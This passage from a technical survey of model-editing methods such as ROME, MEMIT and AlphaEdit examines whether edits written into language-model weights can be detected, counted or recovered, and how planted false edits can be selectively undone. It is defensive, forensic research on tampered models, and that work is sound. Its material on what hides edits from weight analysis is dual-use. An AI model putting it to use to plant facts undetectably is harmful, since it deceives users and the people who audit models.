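To test how this affects the edits, Dong and colleagues took 100 relations and objects from Wikidata, assigned them all to John Smith, and wrote them into a model with MEMIT in one batch. For comparison, they assigned the same relations and objects to 100 different people. They also tested MEMIT-Merge, their variant of the method.

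| Success on editing prompts, 100 facts | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Even MEMIT's low scores may overstate its success. PMET, a related editor, scored between 23% and 26% on the John Smith facts in all four models, which suggests that the models could guess roughly a quarter of the answers without any edit. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two facts in a batch and was below 50% with ten. Fine-tuning, which does not assign a target value to each key, did about as well on GPT-J with one subject (52%) as with 100 (47%).

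CounterFact is not well suited to studying this problem because it has at most four records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces S²RKE, a dataset built from the YAGO knowledge base. It has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, with at least three per subject and 4.9 on average. In one record, the edits change the location of the film *Double Xposure* from China to a Polish county and its date from 2012 to 1910, and add 15 minutes to its running time.

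ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when edits shared a subject than when the same number of edits had different subjects, whether the edits came in one batch or one after another. Three other editors performed almost the same in both cases, but they were less effective to begin with. The tests covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and each used 30 different sets of edits.

Duan and colleagues found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. They repeated the comparison with two edits to GPT-J and measured the cosine similarity between the two edits' keys. When both edits concerned the same subject, the similarity was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

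If ROME writes a second fact at exactly the same key as the first, it cancels the first edit. The total change to the weights then depends only on the last value, so the first edit can't be recovered from it.

### When the wording changes the key

The keys for two facts about one subject are similar but not identical when the relation comes before the subject in the prompts. C⁻¹ can then separate them further than their cosine similarity suggests, because it enlarges differences along directions rarely found in the keys of ordinary text.

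For example, suppose the keys are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If C is the identity matrix, the largest error amplification is 51. If ordinary text activates the second direction much less than the first, so that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, the overlap kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ becomes 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0 and the amplification falls to 1.5. The two edits then no longer interfere, and both residuals are easy to recover.

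However, this works only with the editor's own prompts. A neutral sentence about the same subject might produce the key (1, 0), for which the update adds (r₁ + r₂)/3, an equal mixture of both edits. KSTER's fixed sentence would therefore be enough to find the subject but not to separate its facts. To separate them using the weights, an attacker would need to know the wording of each relation, which is part of what they are trying to learn.

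The same effect can make the edits themselves fragile. In models edited with MEMIT-Merge, Liu and colleagues measured how far the layer's output moves when a user asks for a fact in a different form. On Qwen2.5-7B it moved by 26.1 on average, but the model tolerated a random shift of only 23.3 before it lost the edited answer. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4. On Llama 3.1 the same replacement reduced it from 2.6 to 2.2, still above that model's tolerance of 1.7, so C cannot be the only cause.

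### Storing several facts in one vector

MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for a single value vector per subject. For example, it looks for one vector that makes the model name both John Smith's father and his employer, rather than a separate vector for each fact. This is possible because the layers after the edit also process the question and can use the same vector differently for each relation. Dong and colleagues report that MEMIT-Merge succeeds more than 90% of the time at batch sizes where MEMIT succeeds about 50% of the time. With 100 facts about one person, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on between half and three quarters of them.

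With the merged vector, someone reading the weights finds one edit that contains several facts instead of many edits they can't tell apart. The recovery formula works again, with one key and one residual per subject. But it returns all the edited facts about John Smith as a single vector, and it can't split that vector by relation.

One measurement suggests that a split might be possible. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients that different relations of one subject produce during the search for the merged vector. The gradients were almost perpendicular, with average cosines between 0.04 and 0.08 on Qwen2.5-7B and only slightly higher on Llama 3.1. If each relation had the same direction for every subject, one could look for each fact along its relation's direction. But Liu and colleagues compared relations only within a subject, so their result doesn't show whether a relation's direction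 stays the same across subjects.

The merged vector also has to be recovered more accurately. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated a shift of 92.9 after a single isolated edit but only 23.3 after a merged one, so a recovered merged residual would need to be about four times as accurate to produce the edited answers when tested in the original model.

Liu and colleagues tried to make merged edits more robust with a method called RoSE. It replaces C with the identity matrix and averages the search over eight phrasings of each relation. The table gives success rates on S²RKE when users ask for the facts through instructions instead of the editing prompts.

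| Success on instructions, S²RKE | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 34.3% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 87.3% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge and RoSE both succeeded about 99% of the time when tested with the original wording, so the gap between them is mostly in how well they handle rephrasing. Both did much worse when Liu and colleagues used them to write facts from long conversations into the models in batches of five to ten. On these facts, RoSE's answers had an average word overlap (F1) with the correct answers of 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and 25% on Llama 3.1.

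RoSE would also make it easier for an attacker to find the edited subjects. Without C in the formula, the rows of ΔW are themselves combinations of the keys, so the attacker wouldn't need to estimate C.

### Later layers and output tests

MEMIT edits several layers, but the deeper ones cannot separate facts about the same subject when the subject comes first in the prompt, because the keys are identical in every layer. Depth may help a little when the relation comes first. Liu and colleagues checked layers 7 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B and found that keys for different wordings are slightly further apart in the deeper layers.

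The model's outputs are more promising, because the layers after the edit combine the subject with the relation. After a successful MEMIT-Merge edit, the model gives different answers when asked about John Smith's father and his employer. KSTER's second stage already tests many prompts for each subject and returns a ranked list, so in principle several edited relations could appear near the top.

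But with ordinary MEMIT, the test is probably weakest for these edits. It relies on finding prompts whose answers became more certain, and a blend of conflicting residuals may make the model less certain. Even prompts about unedited relations receive the same blend. The ranking might work better after MEMIT-Merge or RoSE, where each edited relation has its own confident answer.

Sun and colleagues ran KSTER only on CounterFact and zsRE. A random CounterFact batch of 100 would contain few repeated subjects, so the high recall in those experiments is weak evidence of how well the attack handles edits that share a subject. A test on S²RKE would show how many of a subject's relations the second stage can find, and whether it can stop at the right point, since the attack doesn't estimate how many facts each subject has.

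The rank of ΔW does not give that number. Edits with identical keys together add only one to the rank, so below the cap the rank equals the number of distinct keys. For the 100 facts about John Smith stated with his name first, the rank at the shallowest edited layer would be one, the same as for a single edit.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists edits to different relations of one subject as an open problem and calls for editors that take the relation into account. *ALOE* (2026) does this by computing the address from the whole request, and trains this computation to reject questions about other relations of the same subject.

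## Thousands of edits made one after another

A developer who keeps correcting a model adds one update after another to the same matrices, so the difference between the original release and the latest one is the sum of all these updates. In each matrix, a single ROME or MEMIT edit has rank one. An SVD also splits the difference into rank-one parts, but these parts are the original edits only under narrow conditions.

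### When an SVD returns the original edits

The parts of an SVD have perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. Two edits can therefore be the parts only if their keys are perpendicular and their residuals are too. The edits must also differ in size, meaning the length of the residual times the length of the input direction. Let C be the identity matrix, and take one edit with key (1, 0) and residual (3, 0) and another with key (0, 1) and residual (0, 1):

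```
 3   0            1   0            0   0
 0   1   =  3 ×   0   0   +  1 ×   0   1
```

This matrix has only one SVD, and its parts are the two edits. If both residuals have length 2 instead, the sum splits in more than one way:

```
 2   0       2   0       0   0       1   1       1  -1
 0   2   =   0   0   +   0   2   =   1   1   +  -1   1
```

Both splits are valid SVDs, and any other pair of perpendicular input directions would also give one. The SVD a program returns depends on its algorithm.

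A slight overlap between two edits of equal size makes the singular directions unique, but those directions don't match the individual edits. Suppose both edits have size s, their keys k₁ and k₂ have cosine similarity c, and their residuals have cosine similarity d. The singular values are s√((1 + c)(1 + d)) and s√((1 − c)(1 − d)), and the corresponding input directions are k₁ + k₂ and k₁ − k₂. Each singular component is an equal mix of the two edits, even if c and d are only 0.01.

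Edits mix less when they differ more in size. Suppose two edits have perpendicular keys and their residuals have a cosine of 0.1. If one edit is three times as large as the other, the first input direction is 2° from the larger edit's key. If it is 5% larger, the angle is 32°, where 45° would be an equal mix. In a series of a thousand edits, many pairs will differ in size by less than 5%.

The two-edit formula extends to N edits of equal size s in which every pair of keys has cosine c and every pair of residuals has cosine d. The largest singular value is s√((1 + (N − 1)c)(1 + (N − 1)d)), and the other N − 1 are all s√((1 − c)(1 − d)). With both cosines at 0.05, the largest is about 6s for 100 edits and 51s for 1,000, while the others stay at 0.95s. The part with the largest singular value combines all the keys and all the residuals in equal shares. The remaining parts have equal singular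 values, so their directions are arbitrary. There are still N nonzero singular values, up to the rank cap, but none of the parts is an individual edit.

With real editors, the input direction in ΔW is C⁻¹k, where k is the key. Multiplying ΔW by C turns this direction into k, so one would apply the SVD to ΔW C. The same conditions then apply to the keys themselves.

### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

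Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to edit GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records, with no subject repeated within a set, and wrote each set into a model. After every few edits, they tested the model on the earlier edits and on four language tasks.

At first, ROME wrote nearly every new fact successfully, but the model slowly lost some of the earlier edits and its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit made the model lose almost everything ROME had written, fail the language tasks, and stop taking new edits reliably.

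MEMIT lasted longer. Gupta and colleagues used it to write 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, and the model collapsed after about 1,400. Before then, MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

They also measured the distance between the edited weights and the original ones, which rose gradually and then jumped at the collapse. Each of ROME's disabling edits ruined a fresh model when applied alone. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ on average, compared with 8.2 × 10⁻⁷). MEMIT's disabling edits did not ruin a fresh model, so its collapse seems to depend on the earlier edits.

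The distance is therefore a poor way to count edits. If edits of equal size are perpendicular to one another, N of them move the weights √N times as far as one does, so a single disabling edit would look like 160,000 normal ones. However, an SVD should work best on a disabling ROME edit, because it is so much larger than the others. If a developer released a model just after such an edit, the first input direction of ΔW, multiplied by C, should nearly equal the edit's key. One could then compare it with the keys of known subjects. Gupta and colleagues did not try this, and it would identify only the edit that broke the model.

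### Growth of the largest singular value

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, edited LLaMA-2 7B with CounterFact facts, one at a time, and computed the largest singular value of the accumulated update. For editors that change several layers, they picked one of those layers at random.

| Largest singular value | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
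|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

The paper explains the growth with the example of N identical edits, whose sum has a largest singular value N times that of one edit, so going from 10 to 200 edits would multiply it by 20. If the edits were perpendicular and of equal size, the value would stay constant. Over the same range, ROME's value rose by a factor of 8 and MEND's by 14, which suggests that MEND's updates are more alike than ROME's.

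MEMIT's value rose by a factor of 125, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. The largest singular value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of its terms' largest singular values, so the 100 edits that raised the value from 23 to 935 must have had largest singular values averaging at least 9.1, more than the first ten edits had produced together. The later edits were therefore probably much larger than the early ones, perhaps because MEMIT was computing them on a model that was already failing. An SVD of the summed edits would then mostly describe the late ones.

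Ma and colleagues focus on the condition number of the edited matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. They prove an upper limit on how far a layer's key would have to move to keep the layer's output fixed after an edit, and this limit rises with the condition number. In their experiments, the largest singular value grew while the smallest barely changed, so the condition number rose. Each edit could therefore do more damage than the one before, although an upper limit does not show that it will.

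The condition number cannot be converted into a number of edits either, because the damage depends on the model. With zsRE facts, MEMIT reduced LLaMA-2's performance on general tasks to nearly zero by 100 edits, while GPT-2 XL was largely unharmed after 300.

Their remedy, PRUNE, compresses the large singular values of the accumulated update. Let m be the largest singular value of the original W. PRUNE replaces any singular value σ above m with m + log_α(σ/m), where α controls the strength of the compression, and leaves the others unchanged. With PRUNE, LLaMA-2 performed about as well after 100 MEMIT edits as before editing.

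PRUNE changes the singular values of ΔW but keeps its singular vectors, so the rank and row space stay the same. If a developer applies it once, at the end, someone looking for edited subjects can use the same test as before. With the original weights and α, they could also undo the compression by computing each uncompressed singular value σ = m·α^(σ′ − m) from its compressed value σ′.

After making 200 ROME edits to LLaMA-2, Ma and colleagues multiplied the final matrix by the keys of the first 100 facts. The results were far from the values ROME had written. When they applied PRUNE to the combined change from all 200 edits and repeated the multiplication, the results were close to those values. The early values were apparently still in the matrix, but obscured by a few large components that later edits had added. The comparison used only the two main directions in which the values vary,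 so it doesn't show how accurately PRUNE recovered each value.

### Damage to the original directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied the singular parts of Llama 3 8B's own weights, whereas the work discussed so far concerns those of the update. When they kept only the largest parts, which make up 5% of the sum of all singular values, the model retained about 63% of its performance on general language tasks. Adding noise to the largest parts did far more harm than adding the same amount to the smallest.

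They then used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into the model, in 20 rounds of 100. After each round they compared the largest parts of the edited matrix with those of the original. The similarity between the matrices rebuilt from these parts stayed near its starting value until about round 15, then fell sharply. Individual singular vectors turned away from the originals gradually and were nearly perpendicular to them by round 20. The model's performance held up in the early rounds, worsened rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

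Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing corrupts the directions on which general abilities depend. But performance began to fall about five rounds before the first similarity measure did, so that measure is not an early warning. A vector can also drop from the top of the list without being damaged. For example, if the original matrix has parts of size 3 and 1, and the edits raise the second to 10, the new top direction is perpendicular to the old one, but the original part of size 3 is still there in second place.

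Their method, REVIVE, provides stronger evidence. It deletes every component of an update that involves one of the protected input or output directions. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in rounds of 100, MEMIT's success rate on Llama 3 was 62% without REVIVE, not far above chance, and 96% with it. On zsRE, the rates were 0.1% and 83%. But REVIVE also keeps the weights much smaller, so some or all of the improvement may come from making smaller changes rather than from protecting these directions.

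The table shows the second effect in one edited layer of GPT-J. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

| CounterFact edits | Norm with MEMIT | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 156.5 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 161.4 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

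Nobody could reliably count the edits from either column. With REVIVE, the first 2,000 edits added 48 to the norm and the next 8,000 added only 10. Without it, the growth is uneven and probably reflects how badly the model has broken down. The rotation of the singular vectors shows that the matrix has changed heavily, but not which facts were involved.

REVIVE also makes subjects harder to look up, because it removes part of each key's trace. Someone with the original weights could work out the protected directions and correct for the loss, as with AlphaEdit's projection. But Zhang and colleagues recompute the directions from the current matrix before every update, so the correction would only be approximate in later rounds.

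### Taking earlier edits into account

A history-aware editor, such as AlphaEdit or the sequential version of MEMIT, includes the keys of earlier edits among those it tries not to disturb. When MEMIT makes single edits in this way, the matrix it inverts at step t is C + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ. The added terms should protect the earlier edits, but it is less obvious why they also protect the model's general abilities. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) offers an explanation. It proves that, for the same keys and residuals, the accumulated change is smaller than with a history-agnostic editor, which ignores earlier keys. The new terms in the inverse shrink the part of each update that lies along directions used by earlier edits, so the updates overlap less and reinforce one another less.

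The proof assumes that edits do not conflict, meaning that no two updates point in opposing directions overall. Liu and colleagues exclude conflicting edits because two of them can cancel out and return the model to its initial state. A small total change could therefore come from few edits, many well-separated edits, or edits that undid each other.

On Llama 3 8B, the history-aware version of the editor had a success rate of 96.8% over 300 CounterFact edits and 95.6% over 2,000. Without the keys from earlier edits, the rates were 79.7% and zero. Just making the updates smaller did not work as well. Liu and colleagues tried doubling the weight on ordinary text, zeroing the smallest entries of each update, and replacing the earlier keys with random ones. All three slowed the growth somewhat but harmed the edits.

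BetaEdit corrects a weakness in AlphaEdit, whose projector lets through small changes to existing knowledge that add up over thousands of edits. BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on these changes. It also extends the projector so that new edits avoid directions used by earlier ones, and recomputes it every 1,000 edits. The table gives success rates on CounterFact for edits made one at a time, counting an edit as successful only if the new object is the top prediction. All three editors are history-aware.

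| | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit, GPT-J | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit steers new edits away from earlier keys, which makes the input directions closer to perpendicular, one of the conditions for an SVD to work. But the residuals can still overlap, and many of the edits will have similar sizes. Looking up subjects would also be awkward because it would require the projector from each stage, and every projector after the first depends on the keys of earlier edits.

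The protection weakens when keys coincide. To test this, Liu and colleagues placed the edits at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", rather than at the subject. Even with the earlier keys included, the success rate on Llama 3 fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to zero after 2,000. They expect similar trouble when many edits share a subject.

### Linear, logarithmic and constant growth

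*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compares how fast the weights can grow under three kinds of editor. Its limits on this growth assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed length and that the keys cover every direction.

- A history-agnostic editor can add up to the same amount at every step, so the limit on the norm rises in proportion to the number of edits t.
- With a history-aware editor, the matrix inside the inverse grows in proportion to t. The update at step t is then at most a constant divided by t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + log t, the limit grows logarithmically.
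- A batch-equivalent editor, the new proposal, always arrives at the matrix that MEMIT would have written for all the facts so far in one batch. That matrix is a sum of t terms multiplied by the inverse of another sum that grows in proportion to t. The growth cancels and the limit is constant.

After 10,000 edits, the factors that depend on t are 10,000, about 10 and 1. These are worst cases, and the assumption about residuals fails once a model starts to break down. In one run with history-aware MEMIT, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, while success rates and performance on sentiment classification collapsed.

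The batch-equivalent editor finds each target on the original model and then subtracts whatever the earlier edits already add at that key. In a test on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 single CounterFact edits, it succeeded on 98.8% of the facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after all 10,000. The norm of the first edited layer grew steadily:

| Single edits, Qwen3-8B | Norm, CounterFact | Norm, zsRE |
|---|---|---|
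| 2,000 | 177 | 173 |
| 4,000 | 188 | 183 |
| 6,000 | 198 | 192 |
| 8,000 | 206 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 212 | 208 |

This is the one case where the overall size (norm) of the weights might help count edits. The norm grows smoothly and keeps growing beyond 4,096 edits, where the rank of this model's matrices stops rising. Someone who knew the editor and its settings could make similar edits to their own copy of the model and compare norms to get a rough count. The error could be large, because a norm of 200 corresponds to 8,000 zsRE edits but only about 6,500 CounterFact edits.

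The equivalence is exact, apart from rounding, for one layer or for several layers with independent targets. When edits to lower layers change the targets for higher layers, as in ordinary MEMIT, the result can differ from that of the batch.

### Why the order is lost

The batch-equivalent editor produces the same final matrix for every order of the edits, so no analysis of the weights can recover the order. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* presents this equivalence as a way to avoid collapse, but the equivalence also means that the results for single batches apply here. Someone who knows the keys can compute the residuals with the same formula as for a batch, R = ΔW K (I + G⁻¹).

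The order of edits made by a history-aware editor can't be read from the final weights, because only the total of the edits' contributions is visible. In a single layer, the rows that the first edit contributes to ΔW C contain only its own key, those of the second contain the first two keys, and those of the last can contain all of them. Someone who knows all the keys can write the total as ΔW C = M Kᵀ, where M = ΔW K G⁻¹ has one column per subject, but the total contains no information beyond this.

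If they guess an order, they can compute the last edit's residual from the last column of M, because no other edit contributes to that column. They can then subtract that edit's effect from the other columns, compute the residual of the edit before it, and continue back to the first. This works for any order, and each order gives a different list of residuals that fits the weights perfectly. Ten edits have 3,628,800 possible orders. To choose among them, they would have to check which residuals make the model produce sensible answers.

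The order of the edits matters less with a history-agnostic editor. Each column of M is then one edit's own residual divided by 1 + kᵀC⁻¹k for MEMIT, or by kᵀC⁻¹k for ROME, so one can recover every residual without knowing the order. But the Space Needle edit's residual also includes corrections for earlier edits, so one still needs the order to work out that edit's target value.

### Overwritten edits and buried edits

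Suppose a developer moves the Space Needle to Paris with ROME and later to Rome, using the same key k. Let w be the layer's original output at k, and let v₁ and v₂ be the target values for Paris and Rome. The first edit changes the output by v₁ − w. The second starts from v₁ and changes it by v₂ − v₁. The input direction is the same both times, so the changes add up:

(v₁ − w) + (v₂ − v₁) = v₂ − w

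The target for Paris, v₁, no longer appears in ΔW, which has rank one and is the same matrix that a single edit with target v₂ would have produced. If the second edit had restored the original value w, ΔW would be zero and the model would show no sign of either edit. The search for v₂ runs on the model that outputs Paris, so v₂ might depend slightly on the first edit, but nobody could recover v₁ from v₂.

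MEMIT leaves a remnant of the Paris edit because it doesn't hit its targets exactly. If kᵀC⁻¹k is 9, each edit covers nine tenths of the remaining distance to its target. After both edits, the output has moved by 0.9 (v₂ − w) + 0.09 (v₁ − w). About a tenth of the Paris edit remains, but it is mixed into a single vector and can't be separated out using linear algebra. A history-aware editor with the same targets would move the output by 0.47 (v₂ − w) + 0.47 (v₁ − w). It preserves the old answer as if it were a separate fact, so the correction only half succeeds.

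The forgetting that Gupta and colleagues observed is different, because no subject appeared twice in their sets. Each later edit had a different key and added a little crosstalk at the keys of the earlier ones. If 1,000 later edits each add 3% of a residual at the Space Needle's key, in unrelated directions, the total is about √1000 × 0.03, or 95% of a residual. That could easily be enough to change the model's answer. The edit is still in the weights, though, and someone with all the keys could compute its column of M. This fits Sun and colleagues' subject test, which still found at least 95% of the subjects after ten batches. A forgetting curve measures what the model can still answer, so it may greatly underestimate what an investigator could recover.

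Edits buried under later ones can still become unreadable if the weights grow too much. 16-bit formats keep only two or three significant digits, so larger entries have larger rounding errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the matrix's norm was about 200 times its original value, but the sum of the absolute entries was only about 6 times as large. Most of the growth must therefore be in a small share of the entries. Rounding would erase small early changes in those entries but probably leave many readable in the rest of the matrix.

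The number of edits also imposes a limit, regardless of precision. Zhang and colleagues extended their test on Llama 3 8B to 20,000 CounterFact edits, but the model's keys have only 14,336 dimensions. When there are more edits than dimensions, the keys cannot all be linearly independent, and G no longer has an inverse. Infinitely many lists of residuals would then produce the same weights, so even someone who knew every edited subject could not tell from the weights which list was used.

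## Removing chosen edits and keeping the rest

An edited model may contain useful corrections alongside planted falsehoods, and dropping the components of its weights with the largest singular values removes both. Jiang and colleagues designed gated singular vector shrinkage for someone who wants to undo only some of the edits. This person has the edited model, but neither the original weights nor a record of the editing. They know the subject and relation of each fact they want to undo, and have a prompt for each that needn't match the editor's wording. They know nothing about the edits they want to keep.

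### Gates on the entries of singular vectors

For an edit in a single layer, the method has four steps:

1. Apply an SVD to the edited matrix and take its r largest parts, where r is 256 for GPT-2 XL and 512 for the larger models. Leave the rest of the matrix alone.
2. Attach a gate to every entry of these parts' input and output directions. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the entry.
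3. Rescale each gated direction to its original length and rebuild the matrix.
4. Run the prompts for the listed facts and adjust the gates by gradient descent. Repeat this 1,000 times to undo one fact, or 500 times to undo 50.

All gates start at 0.9. Multiplying a whole direction by 0.9 and then restoring its length changes nothing, so training starts from exactly the edited model.

Since an SVD mixes edits together, it may seem odd to look for single edits inside its parts. The toy layer from the first section shows how gates can still pull them apart. Its two edits have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their sum has the input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scale. Suppose the gates set the first entry of both input directions to zero. Without the rescaling in step 3, the result is:

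```
 before      after
 2   1       0   1
 1   2       0   2
```

The matrix on the right is exactly the second edit. Rescaling would multiply it by about 1.41, so removing one edit would also strengthen the other.

The trick works here because the two keys use different entries. The matrix on the left also fits a pair of edits with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1). For that pair, zeroing the first entry changes the output at both keys and damages both edits. So whether the gates work depends on which keys the editor used, and those can't be determined from the matrix alone.

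### Training the gates

Ideally, the gated model would learn to match the original model on the listed facts. Jiang and colleagues don't have the original, so they substitute a reference model, which is Youssef and colleagues' bottom-rank approximation with the r largest parts removed. The first term of the loss is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the reference and gated models, averaged over the listed prompts.

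The second term limits side effects. Let k be the key, the vector that enters the edited matrix at a given token, and let W_top and W′_top be the matrix's r largest parts before and after gating. The gates change the layer's output at that token by (W′_top − W_top)k. The second term is the average squared length of this change over all tokens in the listed prompts, except the last token of each subject, where the editor wrote the fact. Neither term refers to the edits that should stay. Training also adds random noise to the key at the subject's last token, so that the gates do not depend too closely on one phrasing.

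Jiang and colleagues undid 50 of 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with and without each component of their method. On CounterFact, the full method preserved the edited model's answer for 74% of the other 50 facts. This fell to 61% without the rescaling. Without the second loss term it fell to 23%, close to the reference model's 21%, so the method barely separated the edits to keep from the edits to undo.

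MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers, so for these editors the method gates one layer at a time, from the highest to the lowest. This order is convenient because changing a high layer does not affect the keys in the layers below it. But the loss compares the model's final outputs, so reducing it may push the gates in the highest layer toward undoing the whole edit while the lower layers still contain their parts of it. Those gates could then change more than necessary.

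### Undoing 50 edits out of 100

Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 facts into each of five models, then undid 50 of them together. The table gives results for two models on CounterFact. The first column shows how often the gated model's next token matched the edited model's on the 50 facts to keep. The other columns show how often a model's next token matched the original model's on the 50 facts to undo.

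| 100 CounterFact edits | Facts to keep: gated | Facts to undo: edited model | Facts to undo: gated | Facts to undo: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 74% | 21% | 96% | 95% |
| SimIE, GPT-2 XL | 73% | 18% | 98% | 97% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 84% | 47% | 82% | 83% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 84% | 33% | 84% | 83% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 79% |
| SimIE, Llama 3 8B | 80% | 30% | 74% | 72% |
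| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 55% | 21% | 59% | 61% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 57% | 26% | 50% | 51% |

Each figure is an average of two runs, which sometimes differed by 20 points or more, so small gaps mean little.

The method works far better on GPT-2 XL with ROME (74% and 96%) than on Llama 3 with MEMIT (55% and 59%). The Llama 3 reference model, which has lost most of its edits, still matches the edited model on 24% of the facts to keep, so a score of 55% is only about two fifths of the way from that baseline to 100%. For GPT-2 XL with ROME, 74% is about two thirds of the way.

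On the facts to undo, the gated model does about as well as the reference model in every row, so the 59% for Llama 3 with MEMIT is low mainly because the target was poor. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is clearest for GPT-J with MEMIT, where the reference model was hardly closer to the original than the edited model was. Gating did no better there, and it damaged many other edits, leaving only 58% of the other answers unchanged.

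Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits in a single layer are easier to reverse selectively than edits spread over several, and that this matters more than whether the editor worked in batches or in sequence. The Llama 3 results fit this conclusion, but on GPT-2 XL the multi-layer editors lost fewer of the edits that were meant to be kept.

Undoing one fact usually does less damage than undoing 50. In 100 single-fact trials on Llama 2 7B with CounterFact, the gated model kept 93% of the other answers with ROME and 82% with MEMIT, compared with 75% and 55% when undoing 50 facts. Undoing one ROME edit still changed about seven of the other 99 answers. But GPT-J with SimIE did worse with one fact than with 50, possibly in part because the penalty on side effects was a hundred times weaker in the single-fact trials.

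The method seems to do little harm to the model's general abilities. For Llama 3 with MEMIT edits from zsRE, the gated model scored close to the edited one on six language tasks.

None of these experiments tested what happens when the list of edits to remove is wrong. In practice, a detector would have to supply that list. If the detector misses a harmful edit, that edit stays in the model. If it lists a fact that nobody edited, training pushes the model's answer towards the reference model's, which may differ from the original answer.

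### Re-editing as a simpler alternative

Jiang and colleagues built a baseline that treats each unwanted edit as an error and edits it again with AlphaEdit, in the same layers as the first editor. The target for each listed fact is the reference model's next-token distribution, so both methods have the same information. In each table cell, the first number is agreement with the edited model on the facts to keep, and the second is agreement with the original model on the facts to undo.

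| 50 of 100 edits undone | Gates | Re-editing |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: ROME, GPT-2 XL | 74% / 96% | 85% / 85% |
| CounterFact: ROME, Llama 3 8B | 84% / 76% | 91% / 76% |
| CounterFact: MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 55% / 59% | 77% / 59% |
| CounterFact: MEMIT, GPT-J | 58% / 40% | 94% / 41% |
| zsRE: ROME, GPT-2 XL | 77% / 97% | 47% / 99% |
| zsRE: ROME, Llama 3 8B | 87% / 73% | 86% / 61% |
| zsRE: MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 85% / 97% | 56% / 98% |
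| zsRE: MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 49% / 47% | 47% / 38% |
| zsRE: MEMIT, GPT-J | 69% / 98% | 79% / 100% |

On CounterFact, re-editing preserved more of the other edits than the gates did on all five models. This is consistent with the algebra. A re-edit acts at its own subject's key, which is usually nearly perpendicular to the keys of other subjects, while the gates change directions that many inputs use.

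On zsRE, re-editing often preserved fewer edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing many facts interferes with earlier edits, particularly when several facts share a subject. If only one of two edits about a person is chosen for removal, the re-edit acts at nearly the same key as the edit that should stay.

Another possible reason is that the re-edits on zsRE have similar targets. The prompts are questions, and an unedited model may begin most of its replies with the same word or a line break. The residuals of the re-edits would then point in nearly the same direction, and their crosstalk at other subjects would add up instead of partly cancelling. This would also explain why the damage nearly disappears with only one re-edit. In the single-fact trials, re-editing typically left 96% to 99% of the other answers unchanged on both datasets, more than the gates usually did.

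In two tests on Llama 3, re-editing with AlphaEdit worked better than re-editing with the editor that had made the edits. When Jiang and colleagues re-edited a model that had been edited with MEMIT, agreement with the original model on the CounterFact facts to undo was 59% with AlphaEdit and 10% with MEMIT. For zsRE edits made with ROME, re-editing with AlphaEdit kept 86% of the other answers, compared with 25% for ROME. Someone repairing a model therefore doesn't need to know which editor an attacker used, and may do worse by using the same one.

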